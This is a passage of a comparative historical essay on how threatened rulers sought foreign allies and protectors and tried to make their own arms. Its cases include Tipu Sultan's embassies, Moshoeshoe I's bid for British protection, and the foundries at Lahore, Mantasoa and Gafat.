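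When talks opened at Ghent in August 1814, the British delegates made a permanent Native boundary a condition of peace. The Americans refused, noting that about 100,000 of their citizens already lived beyond the proposed line. No Native delegate was there to reply. After twenty years of war with France, British ministers were unwilling to prolong another war over this demand, and by October they had dropped it.

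In its place, the two governments agreed that the United States would restore the rights and possessions the nations had held in 1811. This promise would still have left the Americans with the Fort Wayne purchase, which they had made in 1809. The United States broke the promise, and Britain did not enforce it. This was a commitment problem, because Britain made its promises in 1812, when it needed the warriors most, and needed them far less once it could make peace without them.

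### Would unity or a firmer ally have been enough?

In June 1811 Harrison told the brothers that all the nations united could not contend with Kentucky alone. But in 1809 he had written privately that 100,000 men could not guard the frontier against scattered attacks if the northwestern nations combined. Both statements may be true, since raiders can make a country too dangerous to settle even if they cannot defeat an army that comes to burn their corn.

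Census figures show how quickly the balance was changing.

| State or territory | Population in 1810 | Population in 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 231,000 | 581,000 |
| Kentucky | 407,000 | 564,000 |
| Tennessee | 262,000 | 423,000 |
| Indiana | 25,000 | 147,000 |

Together these four grew by nearly 80,000 people a year, at least thirteen times the population of Prophetstown. In 1810 they already had more than 100,000 white men of military age. The large southern nations had perhaps 60,000 people, or 12,000 warriors if one person in five fought. With Tecumseh's 3,500 allies and some 2,000 warriors from northern nations that stayed out, a complete union would have had roughly 17,500. Such a force could never have gathered in one place, because it had no way to feed itself there and could not make gunpowder.

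The war of the 1790s is a better guide than the arithmetic. The Ohio nations united and won one of the most complete Native victories ever over the United States, but it held off the Americans for less than three years. A wider union in 1811 would have faced a country with nearly twice as many people as in the 1790s, so it would probably have delayed defeat by some years but not prevented it. By the strict test, the defeat was a failure of capacity, although disunity brought it sooner.

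Firmer British support might have changed more, at least in the north. When the war ended, British and Native forces still held Mackinac, between Lakes Huron and Michigan, and Prairie du Chien on the upper Mississippi. If Britain had also kept control of Lake Erie and refused to make peace without a boundary for Native land, a small Native state might conceivably have formed in the north. By then it could not have included Ohio or southern Indiana. It would have depended on Britain being willing to go to war again whenever settlers crossed the boundary, and in 1817 Britain agreed with the United States to remove nearly all its warships from the Great Lakes.

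## Finding a foreign ally: Tipu Sultan's appeals abroad

Tipu Sultan of Mysore had to look much farther for allies than Tecumseh, who could reach the British by crossing a river. Between 1785 and 1799, Tipu sent envoys to Constantinople, France, Mauritius and Persia, and wrote to the king of Afghanistan. These appeals brought him only about a hundred soldiers, and the East India Company used their arrival to publicly justify attacking him.

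### What Tipu knew and what he wanted

Hasan concludes from Tipu's correspondence that he was more conscious of British designs on India than any other Indian prince. His 1785 orders to his ambassadors support this. He told them to describe to Louis XVI how the English had established their power in India and mistreated its people. That account was part of a plea for help, but the orders also contain an explanation of European dominance that Tipu had less reason to invent. He believed that Muslim states had declined because they neglected trade and industry, and that Europeans were coming to dominate them by taking both seriously.

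Open's *Mysore’s Allies* quotes a French colonel who thought Tipu understood the danger of letting any European nation near him grow too powerful. Tipu seems to have seen the same danger in France, since he wanted French troops to serve under his command and Mysore's laws.

Besides soldiers, Tipu wanted recognition as a ruler, trading rights, and craftsmen who could make guns, clocks, glass and porcelain. His father Haidar had been a general, not a king, and Choudhury (2023) recounts in *Tipu and the Turks* that in 1783 the Mughal emperor gave in to British pressure and refused to invest Tipu formally as a ruler. Recognition from another great Muslim court would help to establish his legitimacy.

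Tipu Sultan looked overseas partly because he had few allies nearby. Hasan thinks Tipu could have won over the Marathas and the Nizam by returning the land Haidar had taken from them, but that this would have reduced Mysore to a third-rate power.

His wars on smaller neighbours were easier to avoid. Gandhi describes in *Modern South India* how Tipu crushed a revolt in Coorg, the hill country between his capital and the coast, and killed or forcibly converted many of its people. Coorg's raja escaped from Mysore's custody in 1788 and later helped the Company. Tipu's attack on Travancore gave Cornwallis his occasion for the war of 1790–92. During that war the chiefs of Malabar, who had also rebelled against Tipu, became the Company's tributaries in return for their lands.

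These wars deprived Tipu of possible allies and gave his enemy safe routes to his borders. But treating Coorg more gently would not have won over the Marathas or the Nizam.

### The embassy to Constantinople

Tipu's embassy to the Ottoman sultan, about 900 people in four ships, left the Malabar coast on 9 March 1786. His ambassadors were to ask for troops, whom Tipu would pay, and for craftsmen and trading privileges. They were also to offer his port of Mangalore in exchange for Basra, a port at the head of the Persian Gulf. Choudhury points out that the plan for Basra resembled the Company's fortified trading posts in India. Tipu would garrison a warehouse with his own men, pay for it from local taxes and send the surplus to the sultan.

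One ship burned near Basra, killing about 50 people. Unrest along the rivers then delayed the party for months, and it did not reach Constantinople until September 1787. According to Hasan, about 400 men had left Basra, but plague and cold had reduced them to 70 by the end of January. Ottoman officials had counted 330 at Baghdad, perhaps leaving out servants. Only a handful of the original 900 returned to India in December 1789.

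The Ottomans had gone to war with Russia in August 1787, a month before the envoys arrived, and Austria joined Russia the following February. France, their traditional ally, could do little for them. Sultan Abdülhamid I needed British goodwill, and Mysore could not help him against Russia. Hasan infers this explanation from the diplomatic situation, but Choudhury's archival work lends it some support. While the envoys were in the capital, Ottoman officials asked the British ambassador for information about Tipu and his kingdom. The Company's agent at Basra had already warned London about the embassy's commercial aims.

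Abdülhamid gave Tipu's envoys robes, a jewelled sword and shield, and friendly letters, but no troops or trading rights. Hasan says the sultan also gave Tipu permission to use the title of an independent king. Choudhury reads the sultan's letters as placing Tipu below the Mughal emperor, so even this recognition may have been less than Tipu wanted.

Gandhi calls Tipu's missions to the west ill-conceived, ill-prepared, ill-timed and expensive. The cost is hard to defend, but the timing was partly bad luck. The Ottomans were at peace with Russia when the ships sailed, and the war began while the envoys were travelling.

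### The embassy to Louis XVI

Tipu had ordered the same envoys to continue to Paris, but in 1787 he sent a separate mission there. Three ambassadors and their party, 45 people in all, left Pondicherry in July on a ship that the French governor in Mauritius had provided. They took more than ten months to reach Toulon, and Louis XVI received them at Versailles on 10 August 1788.

The ambassadors proposed a ten-year war against the British in India. Louis would send 10,000 soldiers, and Tipu would pay and command them. In return, France would receive territory around Pondicherry and Madras and, once the allies had conquered them, Bengal and Bihar. The ambassadors also complained that France had made peace with Britain in 1783 and left Mysore to fight on alone. For that reason, Tipu's orders of 1785 had asked for a promise that neither side would make a separate peace.

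By then the French government had little interest in such a war. Fighting in the American War of Independence had nearly bankrupted it, and it had assured Britain that it would discuss nothing hostile with Tipu's envoys. The new navy minister, the Comte de la Luzerne, thought France could not recover its influence in India, and the government had decided to withdraw its troops from India to Mauritius. Officials altered the ambassadors' speech to avoid offending the British.

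Louis offered craftsmen and seeds, and promised troops if France and Britain went to war and Tipu joined in. But the two allies never needed each other at the same time. During the war of 1790–92, France was at peace with Britain and in the middle of a revolution. When the new French Republic went to war with Britain in 1793 and urged Tipu to attack, he had just lost half his territory, and the Company was holding two of his sons hostage.

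Tipu replied that all his misfortunes came from his connection with the French, and that he would act only under a treaty ratified in Paris. In April 1796 a French agent signed an alliance with him, but the Directory, which then governed France, did not act on it. British sea power had restricted the French navy, and the Directory wanted no new commitments in India.

### The appeal to Zaman Shah

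*Narrative Sketches*, a British account of the conquest of Mysore, uses captured papers to show that Tipu also corresponded with the Afghan king, Zaman Shah, about the king's long-threatened invasion of India. The victors had reason to make this correspondence look dangerous. But the appeal made sense, since an Afghan invasion would have forced the Company to move troops north.

Zaman Shah reached Lahore at the end of 1798 and turned back in early January. Lahore is about 1,300 miles from Tipu's capital, Seringapatam, and an Afghan army would have had to cross Sikh and Maratha territory to reach it. Sir John Shore, Wellesley's predecessor, doubted that it could overcome Sikh and Maratha resistance while keeping such a long supply line open. Any advance would also have threatened the Marathas, whom Tipu wanted on his side. The Company was not yet Zaman Shah's neighbour, so he had less reason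 than Tipu to risk an army against it.

### A hundred men from Mauritius

Around the beginning of 1797 a French privateer put in at Mangalore. Its captain, François Ripaud, claimed that 10,000 French troops were ready to help Mysore. Some of Tipu's officers thought he was an impostor. According to a note in Alexander Beatson's *View of the Origin and Conduct* (1800), a British history of the war, Tipu detained Ripaud and questioned him about what the French could do. Tipu then accepted Ripaud's claim.

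In October Tipu sent two envoys to Mauritius, then called the Isle of France. They travelled as merchants, with orders to reveal their purpose only to the island's chief authorities. When they arrived in January 1798, Governor-General Malartic welcomed them in public. The envoys asked for 6,000 soldiers and 200 cannon for a war that would continue until no English soldier remained in India. Malartic had about 700 men, too few even to defend the island.

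At the end of the month Malartic issued a proclamation announcing that Tipu wanted an alliance to expel the British. It invited volunteers, including the island's "Free Citizens of colour", and promised an advantageous rate of pay. About 80 men enlisted. With their officers, roughly a hundred sailed in March, though contemporary counts range from 15 or 20 to 150. In a letter published by Macquarie University, their commander, Chappuis, reported that they captured two English ships on the way, off Tellicherry on the Malabar coast.

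Historians have puzzled over why Malartic made the request public. The Company's chairman suspected a French trick to draw Britain into war with Tipu, while Beatson blamed Tipu's envoys, saying their agents had distributed the proclamation. Hasan argues more convincingly that Malartic wanted to help but had no troops to spare, so he appealed to the public for volunteers without thinking through the consequences. Tipu's orders for secrecy also make it unlikely that he wanted the publicity.

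### Cause or pretext?

A Calcutta newspaper printed the proclamation on 8 June 1798. Beatson acknowledges that Wellesley at first doubted it was genuine. Wellesley nevertheless told General George Harris at Madras to consider how to assemble an army. Confirmation soon came from the Cape of Good Hope. The National Archives catalogue lists minutes that Wellesley wrote about Tipu on 18 and 20 June. On 26 June he ordered the armies to assemble.

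Madras replied that its army could barely defend itself, so Wellesley spent the next months preparing for war. He wrote Tipu friendly letters that did not mention the proclamation, and he even gave up the Company's claim to a disputed district.

Napoleon Bonaparte landed in Egypt in early July. The news came too late to explain Wellesley's orders in June, but it greatly strengthened his case. A French army was now on the way to India, and the British intercepted a letter from Bonaparte to Tipu. The invasion also turned the Ottomans against the French. Sultan Selim III, Abdülhamid's successor, needed British help to recover Egypt, and he wrote to Tipu urging him to make peace with Britain. Wellesley forwarded the letter in January 1799.

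Beatson argued that Tipu had ratified Malartic's proclamation by letting the volunteers land openly, receiving his envoys with honour and taking most of the men into his service. Hasan calls the war an act of aggression, arguing that no alliance was in force and that an independent ruler had every right to make one. Soracoe (2013), in *Tyrant! Tipu Sultan and the Reconception of British Imperial Identity, 1780-1800*, adds that expansionist governors-general deliberately vilified Tipu so that the British public would accept preventive war as defence.

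Tipu's hostility to the British was real. In July 1798 he appointed another embassy to ask Paris for 12,000 troops, but in December he told Wellesley that a merchant ship had merely brought back some forty Frenchmen looking for work.

Tipu posed much less danger than he intended. Wellesley wrote in August that he did not expect Tipu to get much help from Mauritius. At the end of October he learned that Nelson had destroyed Bonaparte's fleet at the Battle of the Nile, which made a French expedition to India far less likely. Harris and Wellesley's brother Arthur had favoured giving Tipu a chance to explain himself, but Wellesley wanted to strike him at a time "of his disappointment, and of his probable dejection".

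Wellesley attacked largely because French help had failed to arrive. The proclamation probably determined when the war came and made it easier to justify in London. But he had come to India intending to expand British power, and he might well have found another reason to attack.

On 9 January 1799 Wellesley finally wrote to Tipu about the proclamation and demanded that he answer within a day of receiving the letter. Tipu agreed to receive a British negotiator, but Wellesley ordered the invasion on 3 February, before Tipu's reply reached him.

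### The campaign of 1799

Harris marched from Vellore with nearly 21,000 men, and about 16,000 more joined him from Hyderabad. Another 6,420 came from the west coast through Coorg. Tipu tried to destroy this smaller army first, attacking with fewer than 12,000 men. Macquarie's *Journal of the Campaign & Capture of Seringapatam* dates the battle to 6 March. Tipu surprised and surrounded an advance brigade but withdrew after reinforcements arrived.

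Harris had entered Mysore on 5 March. His army and the Hyderabad force together had at least 96,000 bullocks and covered only about five miles a day. Tipu lost a battle at Malvalli, then waited on the road Cornwallis used in 1791. He had destroyed the forage there, but Harris crossed the Kaveri River at another ford without opposition and reached Seringapatam in early April.

In the middle of the month Harris discovered that he had only eighteen days' rice left, even at half rations. When Tipu asked for terms, Harris demanded half his kingdom, two crore rupees (20 million), and four sons and four generals as hostages. Tipu refused. On 4 May about 5,000 men stormed the fort through a breach in the wall and took it in about an hour. Tipu died in the fighting.

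Hasan blames treachery, especially by the minister Mir Sadiq, who supposedly drew the guards away from the breach by offering them their pay. The charge appears in a Mysore chronicle and in accounts by Frenchmen who had served Tipu. It may be true, though people on a losing side are often quick to suspect treason. Harris's food was due to run out around 6 May, so holding out a few more days might have mattered.

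### Judging a distant patron

When Seringapatam fell, Tipu's envoys to Paris had got no farther than Mauritius. A second embassy to Constantinople never got past Basra, and a mission to Persia was still on its way home. The city fell only ninety days after Wellesley ordered the invasion, while even the trip to Mauritius and back had taken about six months. A ruler who needs help from so far away therefore has to secure it before an attack begins, but asking for it may provoke the attack.

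Before asking for help, a ruler should find out whether the patron would also lose something if he fell, because a common enemy is not enough. The Ottomans had little stake in Mysore's survival and risked a great deal by quarrelling with Britain. France had a better reason to help, but by 1788 its ministers had largely given up on India.

He should then check whether the patron has troops to send and can get them to him in time. In 1797 one trader could have gone to Mauritius, counted the garrison and reported back before Tipu sent any ambassadors. The trader should also have checked who controlled the sea, since even a willing French government would have had to get its transports past the British navy.

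Finally, an enemy who learns of the request can infer that the ruler is preparing for war and, if the request is refused, that he is still weak. Asking makes sense only if the likely gain from the help outweighs the likely damage from being attacked sooner. Tipu tried to reduce that risk by keeping his request secret, but he could not make Malartic do the same.

The Marathas were much closer. Their relations with Tipu had improved after 1792, but Hasan finds that Tipu made no serious effort to get their military help until Wellesley had completed his preparations. Tipu's envoys reached Poona only at the end of 1798. Baji Rao and Daulat Rao Shinde then planned to attack the Nizam and draw the Company's forces away from Mysore. They gave up the plan when the Company's agent warned them that it would mean war.

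## Choosing a protector: Moshoeshoe I and British annexation in 1868

Tipu's would-be protectors were months away and had little to lose if he fell. Moshoeshoe I, king of the Basotho in southern Africa, had Britain as a neighbor, and Britain had its own reasons to hold back his enemy. He asked to become a subject of Queen Victoria in 1861, but Britain did not annex his country until 1868, after he had lost most of its farmland.

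Moshoeshoe was born in about 1786, the son of a minor chief. During the wars and famines that scattered the region's peoples in the 1820s, he moved his followers to Thaba Bosiu, a steep-sided plateau of less than a square mile. He gave land to refugees and even to defeated enemies, and together they became the Basotho. After mounted raiders with guns attacked them, he began collecting guns and horses. By 1843 he had more of both than any other chief in South Africa, though most of the guns were outdated flintlocks.

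The best fields lay in the valley of the Caledon River. Boers, Dutch-speaking farmers who had left Britain's Cape Colony, asked to live there in the 1830s. In his *Letter to Sir George Grey, 1858* (Fordham University), Moshoeshoe told the governor of the Cape that he had only lent them the land. In the late 1840s he learned that they were buying and selling the farms as their own and driving out his people. If his account is accurate, he had recognised the threat by then. He wrote it ten years later to win over an arbitrator, but his earlier appeals to Britain support it.

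### Courting Britain

French Protestant missionaries came to the kingdom in 1833 at Moshoeshoe's invitation. One of them, Eugène Casalis, became his friend and adviser, and Royal Collection Trust's *Les Bassoutos* credits Casalis with a large part in persuading Moshoeshoe to seek British protection. Majeke's *The Role of the Missionaries in conquest* calls the missionaries "the agents of British interests". Their advice did eventually suit Britain, but they also opposed British officials when Basotho land was at stake, which made them useful to Moshoeshoe too.

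An 1843 treaty made Moshoeshoe Britain's ally and granted him £75 a year in money or ammunition. In 1848 Britain annexed the country between the Orange and Vaal rivers, and its troops defeated a Boer revolt there. In a letter included in Christie's *Early Letters of the Border Disputes*, Moshoeshoe thanked the Queen and said he had been hurrying to help with his warriors. A year later the British resident, Major Henry Warden, drew a boundary that took much of the disputed farmland from him. Moshoeshoe later wrote that he signed the map because he was told that refusing would start a great war.

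Moshoeshoe did not rely on Britain alone. In 1851 his men and their allies defeated Warden's force at Viervoet. That year he also offered the Boer leader Andries Pretorius an alliance against the British, according to South African History Online's *The three Basotho Wars (1858-68) and the formation of Lesotho*.

In December 1852 General George Cathcart, the new governor, arrived with about 2,500 men and demanded 10,000 cattle and 1,000 horses within three days as compensation for thefts. Moshoeshoe begged him not to talk of war, warning that "a dog when beaten will show his teeth". He could not collect the cattle in time. On 20 December the Basotho fought Cathcart's troops on the Berea plateau, inflicted heavy losses and forced them to retreat.

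Moshoeshoe could have claimed a victory, but at midnight he wrote to Cathcart asking for peace: "you have shown your power—you have chastised—let it be enough". Cathcart replied that he had taken enough cattle and was satisfied, and led his army home. The Cape Town Mail's *The General and the Caffre Chief* reported the battle as Moshoeshoe's defeat. The letter let Cathcart leave without disgrace, so Britain did not need to send a larger army to restore its reputation.

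### What the mountain could not protect

In 1854 Britain decided that the territory cost too much and left it to the Boers, who founded the Orange Free State. Nobody fixed the new republic's border with the Basotho. Lelimo finds in *The reasons for the annexation of Lesotho 1868 a new perspective* that the British commissioner, Sir George Clerk, reassured Moshoeshoe about his land while telling the settlers the opposite. Clerk also agreed to an embargo on arms and ammunition for the Basotho.

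The Free State declared war in March 1858. Moshoeshoe ordered his people to fall back towards Thaba Bosiu and let the Boers spend their fury "upon an empty land". The Boers burned villages and corn but found the mountain well defended and went home, while Basotho raiders burned farms behind them. The Free State then asked for a truce. Many of Moshoeshoe's people wanted to recover their losses by raiding, but he agreed to the truce because Sir George Grey had offered to mediate. Grey awarded the Free State more land, even though, in Lelimo's view, Moshoeshoe had won the war. Lelimo argues that Grey hoped to bring the Free State into a federation of white-ruled states.

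In 1865 the Free State attacked again, this time with better cannon. Its men twice failed to storm Thaba Bosiu and lost one of their commandants, Louw Wepener. But the Basotho had driven their herds onto the plateau, where there was not enough water or grass, and the besiegers camped around it to stop the animals escaping. *Important from Basutoland*, a report in New Zealand's West Coast Times, described thousands of animals dead of thirst and starvation, and Basotho women and children crowding into the Boer camp.

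Moshoeshoe's son Molapo made a separate peace, and in April 1866, with food running out, Moshoeshoe signed away most of his arable land. The Free State was slow to distribute it to farmers, so Basotho drifted back. War resumed in July 1867. The Boers overran everything except Thaba Bosiu and destroyed the crops, and people starved.

The Boers never captured Thaba Bosiu, Moshoeshoe's mountain stronghold, in three wars. By 1867 they hardly needed to, because they could burn the harvest every year and the Basotho could not stop them.

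Moshoeshoe could have fought on from the plateau while his people went hungry, or submitted to the Free State. During the siege, the Free State had demanded the mountain and its munitions, land along the Caledon, 30,000 cattle and 60,000 sheep as compensation, another 15,000 cattle and horses for the cost of the war, and a magistrate at Thaba Bosiu to supervise him. British rule would also have ended his independence, but it might have let him keep some of the land, arms and authority he would have lost to the Free State.

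### Why Britain refused for years

Moshoeshoe had given his reasons in his request of December 1861, printed in *The Basutos* (Lagden, 1909). He wrote that he was "not perhaps altogether unable to defend my own country", but he could not free it from the constant expectation of attack, which stopped people building and farming.

The new governor, Sir Philip Wodehouse, sent two commissioners in February 1862 to find out what Moshoeshoe meant. They told him that a subject of the Queen would have to accept British rules and magistrates. He replied that magistrates would be "like a stone that is too heavy" for the Basotho to carry. He wanted one British agent to live with him and advise him. He would continue to rule by Basotho law, and his council would approve any new laws. In return he would give up the right to make war or execute anyone without British consent. He also expected supplies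 of ammunition.

Wodehouse recommended appointing the agent and London approved, but nobody was sent. Lagden, who later governed the country for Britain, called this a lost opportunity to prevent the wars. Wodehouse had already warned that if Britain took charge of Basotho relations with other states and those relations broke down, it would have to intervene, "with all its risks and cost".

Moshoeshoe also damaged his own case in October 1864, when Wodehouse came to settle the boundary and the Basotho claimed land as far as the Vaal River and Bloemfontein, the Free State's capital. Wodehouse thought the claim preposterous and largely upheld Warden's line, but said he would do nothing to enforce it. The Basotho therefore had little reason to withdraw, and the Free State had a ruling it could fight to enforce.

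### Why it agreed in 1868

On 9 December 1867 the colonial secretary, the Duke of Buckingham, authorised Wodehouse to negotiate the annexation of the Basotho to the British colony of Natal. Casalis had been lobbying in London, and a history podcast on iono.fm describes Buckingham as receptive. Buckingham's deputy, Charles Adderley, was willing to intervene if it cost nothing. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 20 March 1868 vol 190 c1975*, Adderley told the Commons that the main aim was to define the boundary and end wars that caused the colony "perpetual cost and disturbance". Basotho taxes would cover the expense.

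Lelimo thinks that Britain's fear of the Free State was the more important immediate cause. The Free State had no coastline and depended on British ports. If it absorbed the Basotho, it might push on to Port St Johns on the Indian Ocean and deal with foreign powers directly. This fear explains better than Adderley's speech why Britain acted when the Free State was close to winning, since the wars had already been costly for ten years. Adderley was also unlikely to announce such a motive in public. Macmillan's *Viewpoints 25.2* also mentions the discovery of diamonds, but this probably mattered little, since the first was found only in 1867 and the rush came later.

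Wodehouse distrusted Natal's government and did not follow the plan. He cut off ammunition supplies to the Free State, and on 12 March 1868 he proclaimed the Basotho British subjects and their country British territory. Eight days later, before the news had reached London, Adderley assured the Commons that the government had "certainly not extended British protection" to Basotho territory.

The result was legally an annexation, though many accounts call it a protectorate, meaning a territory that gives up control of its foreign relations in return for defence. Moshoeshoe got none of the conditions he had proposed in 1862, but he got protection quickly. According to Hansard, Adderley said in May that Wodehouse had gone to the border with only the Cape Mounted Police. Britain could stop the war with a few policemen because the Free State bought its gunpowder through British colonies.

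### The price

In February 1869 Wodehouse and the Free State settled the boundary at Aliwal North, without Moshoeshoe. The Basotho recovered some of what they had signed away in 1866 but lost the land west of the Caledon for good.

| Year | Settlement | Effect on Basotho land |
|---|---|---|
| 1843 | Treaty with Governor Napier | Britain recognised most of the land up to 25–30 miles beyond the Caledon |
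| 1849 | Warden's line | Much of the land with Boer farms went to the British territory |
| 1858 | First treaty of Aliwal North | The Free State gained more land |
| 1864 | Wodehouse's award | Largely confirmed Warden's line |
| 1866 | Treaty of Thaba Bosiu | The Free State took most of the arable land |
| 1869 | Second treaty of Aliwal North | Part of the 1866 loss returned; the Caledon became the main border |

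Judging by the 1843 boundary in *Notes on Basutoland*, the Basotho lost a belt of land 25 miles deep along 120 miles of the river, or roughly 3,000 square miles, and more land farther south. Lagden put the area they kept at a little over 10,000 square miles, most of it mountains.

They protested. *Francois Daumas to Frederick Chesson, December 1869* shows a French missionary helping a London campaigner answer Wodehouse's account, and mentions that one of Moshoeshoe's sons had made the journey too. The boundary did not change, and Moshoeshoe died in March 1870.

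In 1871 Britain handed Basutoland, its name for the country, to the Cape Colony. Even British ownership did not seem secure. *Eugene Casalis to Frederick Chesson, 23 June 1876* relays a report that Britain might give Basutoland and £100,000 to the Free State if it joined a South African confederation. The exchange never happened, but the Basotho had no treaty that would have prevented it.

The worst crisis came in 1879, when the Cape decided to disarm the Basotho. Many of the men had earned their guns by working on the diamond fields, and they had seen what happened to people who could not defend their cattle. Moshoeshoe's son Masopha and grandson Lerotholi led a revolt in September 1880. About 23,000 Basotho fought some 4,000 colonial troops in the Gun War, mostly by ambush and raid, and the Cape could not defeat them. The peace of April 1881 let the Basotho keep their guns if they bought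 licences, which few did.

The Cape no longer wanted a country it could not control, and in 1884 Britain took over direct rule. A resident commissioner governed largely through the chiefs, which was close to what Moshoeshoe had asked for in 1862. Lagden writes that the 1862 talks were a basis for this arrangement.

When South Africa's colonies planned their Union, their politicians wanted to include Basutoland (Mekenye, 2000, *The African Role in the Failure of South African Colonialism 1902 1910*). Basotho chiefs went to London in 1909 to object, and the National Portrait Gallery's *Visit of Basuto Chiefs to the House of Commons* credits their delegation with success. The Union began in 1910 without Basutoland, although the law that created it allowed a later transfer. As late as 1937, a British minister denied knowing of any compact with the Basotho and called the annexation "unconditional"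 (Hansard, 1937, *HC Deb 03 November 1937 vol 328 c951W*). Britain never made the transfer, and Basutoland became independent as Lesotho in 1966.

### Whether it was a success

If success means keeping independence, Moshoeshoe failed, because the Basotho spent 98 years under foreign rule. They also lost so much farmland that many families came to depend on wages from South African mines. Lelimo writes that people in Lesotho have never forgotten the injustice of the "Conquered Territory" on the other side of the Caledon.

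The fairer comparison, however, is with what Moshoeshoe could realistically get in 1868, and by that standard he succeeded. The Free State was close to breaking up his kingdom, and no other protector was within reach. The Basotho kept their chiefs, their language and a country where settlers could not buy land. In South Africa, the Natives Land Act of 1913 reserved only about 7% of the land for Africans. Moshoeshoe might have kept more land if Britain had accepted his offer in 1862, before the two most damaging wars.

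Protection worked partly because Britain wanted, for its own reasons, to keep the Free State away from the sea and could cut off its ammunition, so it did not need to care much about the Basotho. That motive was fragile, since a friendlier Free State might have been worth more to Britain than Basutoland. The Basotho also had no other empire to turn to, while Siam could set two against each other.

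Basutoland had little that British subjects wanted to seize. By 1869 the Free State held much of the best farmland, and nobody had found gold or large diamond deposits in the mountains. Moshoeshoe had also made it harder for outsiders to acquire land by decreeing in 1859 that traders could build shops but never own or sell the ground.

The Basotho also kept enough guns to resist misrule. Britain's reasons for protecting them from the Free State did not keep them safe from the Cape, which they successfully resisted in the Gun War. An Indian ruler in a subsidiary alliance usually lacked the forces to do this, because he was paying for the Company's army instead of his own.

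Lobengula, king of the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe, made a similar bargain but lost his kingdom. In February 1888 he promised Britain not to give up territory without its consent, hoping to keep out the Boers and the Portuguese. But British investors believed his country was rich in gold. That October he signed a paper for agents of the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes. In a letter printed by Macmillan, he complained that he had later learned it gave away all his minerals. Britain granted Rhodes's company a royal charter anyway. Lobengula received rifles as part of the deal, but in 1893 the company's men invaded with machine guns, and he died while fleeing them.

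## Making modern weapons at home

Britain stopped the Free State's war on the Basotho in 1868 by cutting off the Free State's gunpowder. Nobody could have done that to a state that made its own arms, and several rulers in Asia and Africa tried to build the foundries and workshops they needed to do so. Most of them recognised the European threat, and some made very good weapons.

### What it takes to make a gun

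Someone first has to design a weapon or copy one. The makers then need metal of even quality, because a hidden flaw can burst a barrel. They also need machine tools, which cut metal to the same shape every time, so that a factory can make interchangeable parts and a soldier can replace a broken bolt with any other of the same model. Without machine tools, a smith has to file each part to fit one particular gun.

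A finished gun is useless without powder, something to ignite it, and ammunition in bulk. The army also needs trained gunners, and the state needs enough revenue to pay everyone from the miners to the gun crews.

A Southern armoury in the American Civil War shows how much tools matter. *Confederate States Armory at Ashville* (2016) quotes an officer who complained in November 1862 that men working there with makeshift tools had made worthless guns. After spending about a year making proper tools, the armoury expected to produce 150 to 200 rifles a month. Most rulers facing conquest started much further behind than this armoury, whose workers had grown up among machines and could read the same manuals as their enemies.

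### Indian foundries

In late eighteenth-century India the technical gap with Europe was small. Mysore's rockets had iron tubes, which could hold burning powder at a higher pressure than the pasteboard tubes common in Europe. The rockets often flew more than a thousand yards and were hard to aim, but they were good at frightening horses and bullocks. After defeating Mysore's ruler, Tipu Sultan, the British sent captured rockets home, and William Congreve drew on them when he developed Britain's own.

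Roy argues that Indian and European military knowledge was converging because Indian rulers hired so many Europeans. The best-known of these rulers were Tipu, Mahadji Shinde and Ranjit Singh, who ruled the Sikh kingdom of Punjab until 1839. They cast iron cannon under European supervision, and a Scot named Sangster ran Shinde's foundry at Agra. After the battle of Assaye in 1803, Arthur Wellesley wrote that the Maratha guns were good enough for the Company's own army to use, but that Tipu's never had been. Mysore may therefore have been ahead of Europe in rockets but behind it in cannon.

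The Maratha gunners at Assaye kept firing until British infantry reached them. Shinde's arms industry had supplied good guns and men who could use them, but he ran short of officers and money.

The Sikhs came closer to winning. Ranjit Singh's foundries at Lahore copied British field guns, and French officers trained his artillery. At Ferozeshah in December 1845, Sikh guns helped inflict about 2,400 casualties on the British, whose artillery nearly ran out of ammunition. Tej Singh then arrived with a fresh Sikh army but withdrew it without a serious attack.

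Many historians suspect treachery in the Sikh defeat in the First Anglo-Sikh War of 1845–46. Lahore's foundries had made good guns, but the state could not control the army that used them. Since Ranjit Singh's death the army had grown expensive, and its soldiers had elected committees that bargained with the government over pay, so some at court feared it more than they feared the British. The Sikhs lost more than 200 guns in the war. When they fought again in 1849, the British had the stronger artillery and annexed Punjab.

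### Works that depended on foreign craftsmen

In Madagascar, Queen Ranavalona I wanted the Merina kingdom to stop relying on European arms dealers. She employed Jean Laborde, a Frenchman who had survived a shipwreck there in 1831. From about 1837 he built a factory complex at Mantasoa, east of the capital, with a blast furnace and water-powered machinery. More than a thousand people made muskets, cannon and gunpowder there, along with glass, soap and pottery.

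The workers were mostly conscripts doing unpaid labour for the crown and had little reason to keep the works going. In 1857 the queen expelled Laborde for joining a plot against her. Production stopped, and workers wrecked much of the machinery. Mantasoa had made usable weapons for nearly twenty years, but it had no trained people who were able and willing to run it without him. The Merina went back to buying guns and fought the French invasion of 1895 with imported rifles.

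Tewodros II, who became emperor of Ethiopia in 1855, settled a group of German and Swiss missionary craftsmen at Gafat, near his capital at Debre Tabor. *The History of Däbrä Tabor (Ethiopia)* (Pankhurst, 1977) recounts how he ordered them to make mortars and shells. They protested that none of them had learned to cast cannon, and that a European manufacturer could sell him much better ones. But Tewodros wanted "to be quite independent of other nations", and he chained up their servants until they agreed to try.

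The craftsmen consulted books. On their first attempt, the sand in the furnace bricks melted into glass and the metal would not flow. On the second, the metal stopped flowing when the mould was half full. The third worked, and Tewodros rewarded them with 1,000 dollars each. To cast one small mortar, they melted the metal in thirty crucibles over fires that workers fanned with leather hand-bellows, according to a history on the website TWL Ethiopia.

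About 800 Ethiopians eventually worked at Gafat. They made gunpowder, bombs and gun carriages and repaired broken flintlocks. Metal was scarce. After Tewodros looted the churches of Gondar in December 1866, the craftsmen melted down brass crowns to make cannon. By April 1867 rebellion had spread so far that Tewodros feared rebels would seize his gunfounders. He moved them closer to his camp, and most of the works at Gafat were destroyed.

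That September they cast Sebastopol, a mortar that weighed 16,000 pounds. Tewodros then hauled it about 150 kilometres to his mountain fortress at Maqdala, on a carriage as heavy as the mortar. As many as 400 men pulled it, and the army had to build a road as it went, often covering no more than two miles a day.

By then a British army was coming for him, partly because of his search for arms-makers. In 1866 he had sent one of the missionaries to London to ask for more craftsmen and machinery, while holding British envoys and a consul captive. In April 1868, British and Indian troops, some with breech-loading rifles, killed about 700 of his men and lost two of their own. Sebastopol had no effect on the battle. Tewodros shot himself three days later, when the British stormed the fortress.

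Pankhurst calls this the first cannon-making in Ethiopia. It was a remarkable feat of learning, but as a defence policy it went wrong at almost every stage, from metal and tools to transport. Tewodros also put his best craftsmen to work on a siege weapon when his soldiers needed rifles, which Gafat could not make.

### Why copying became harder after 1860

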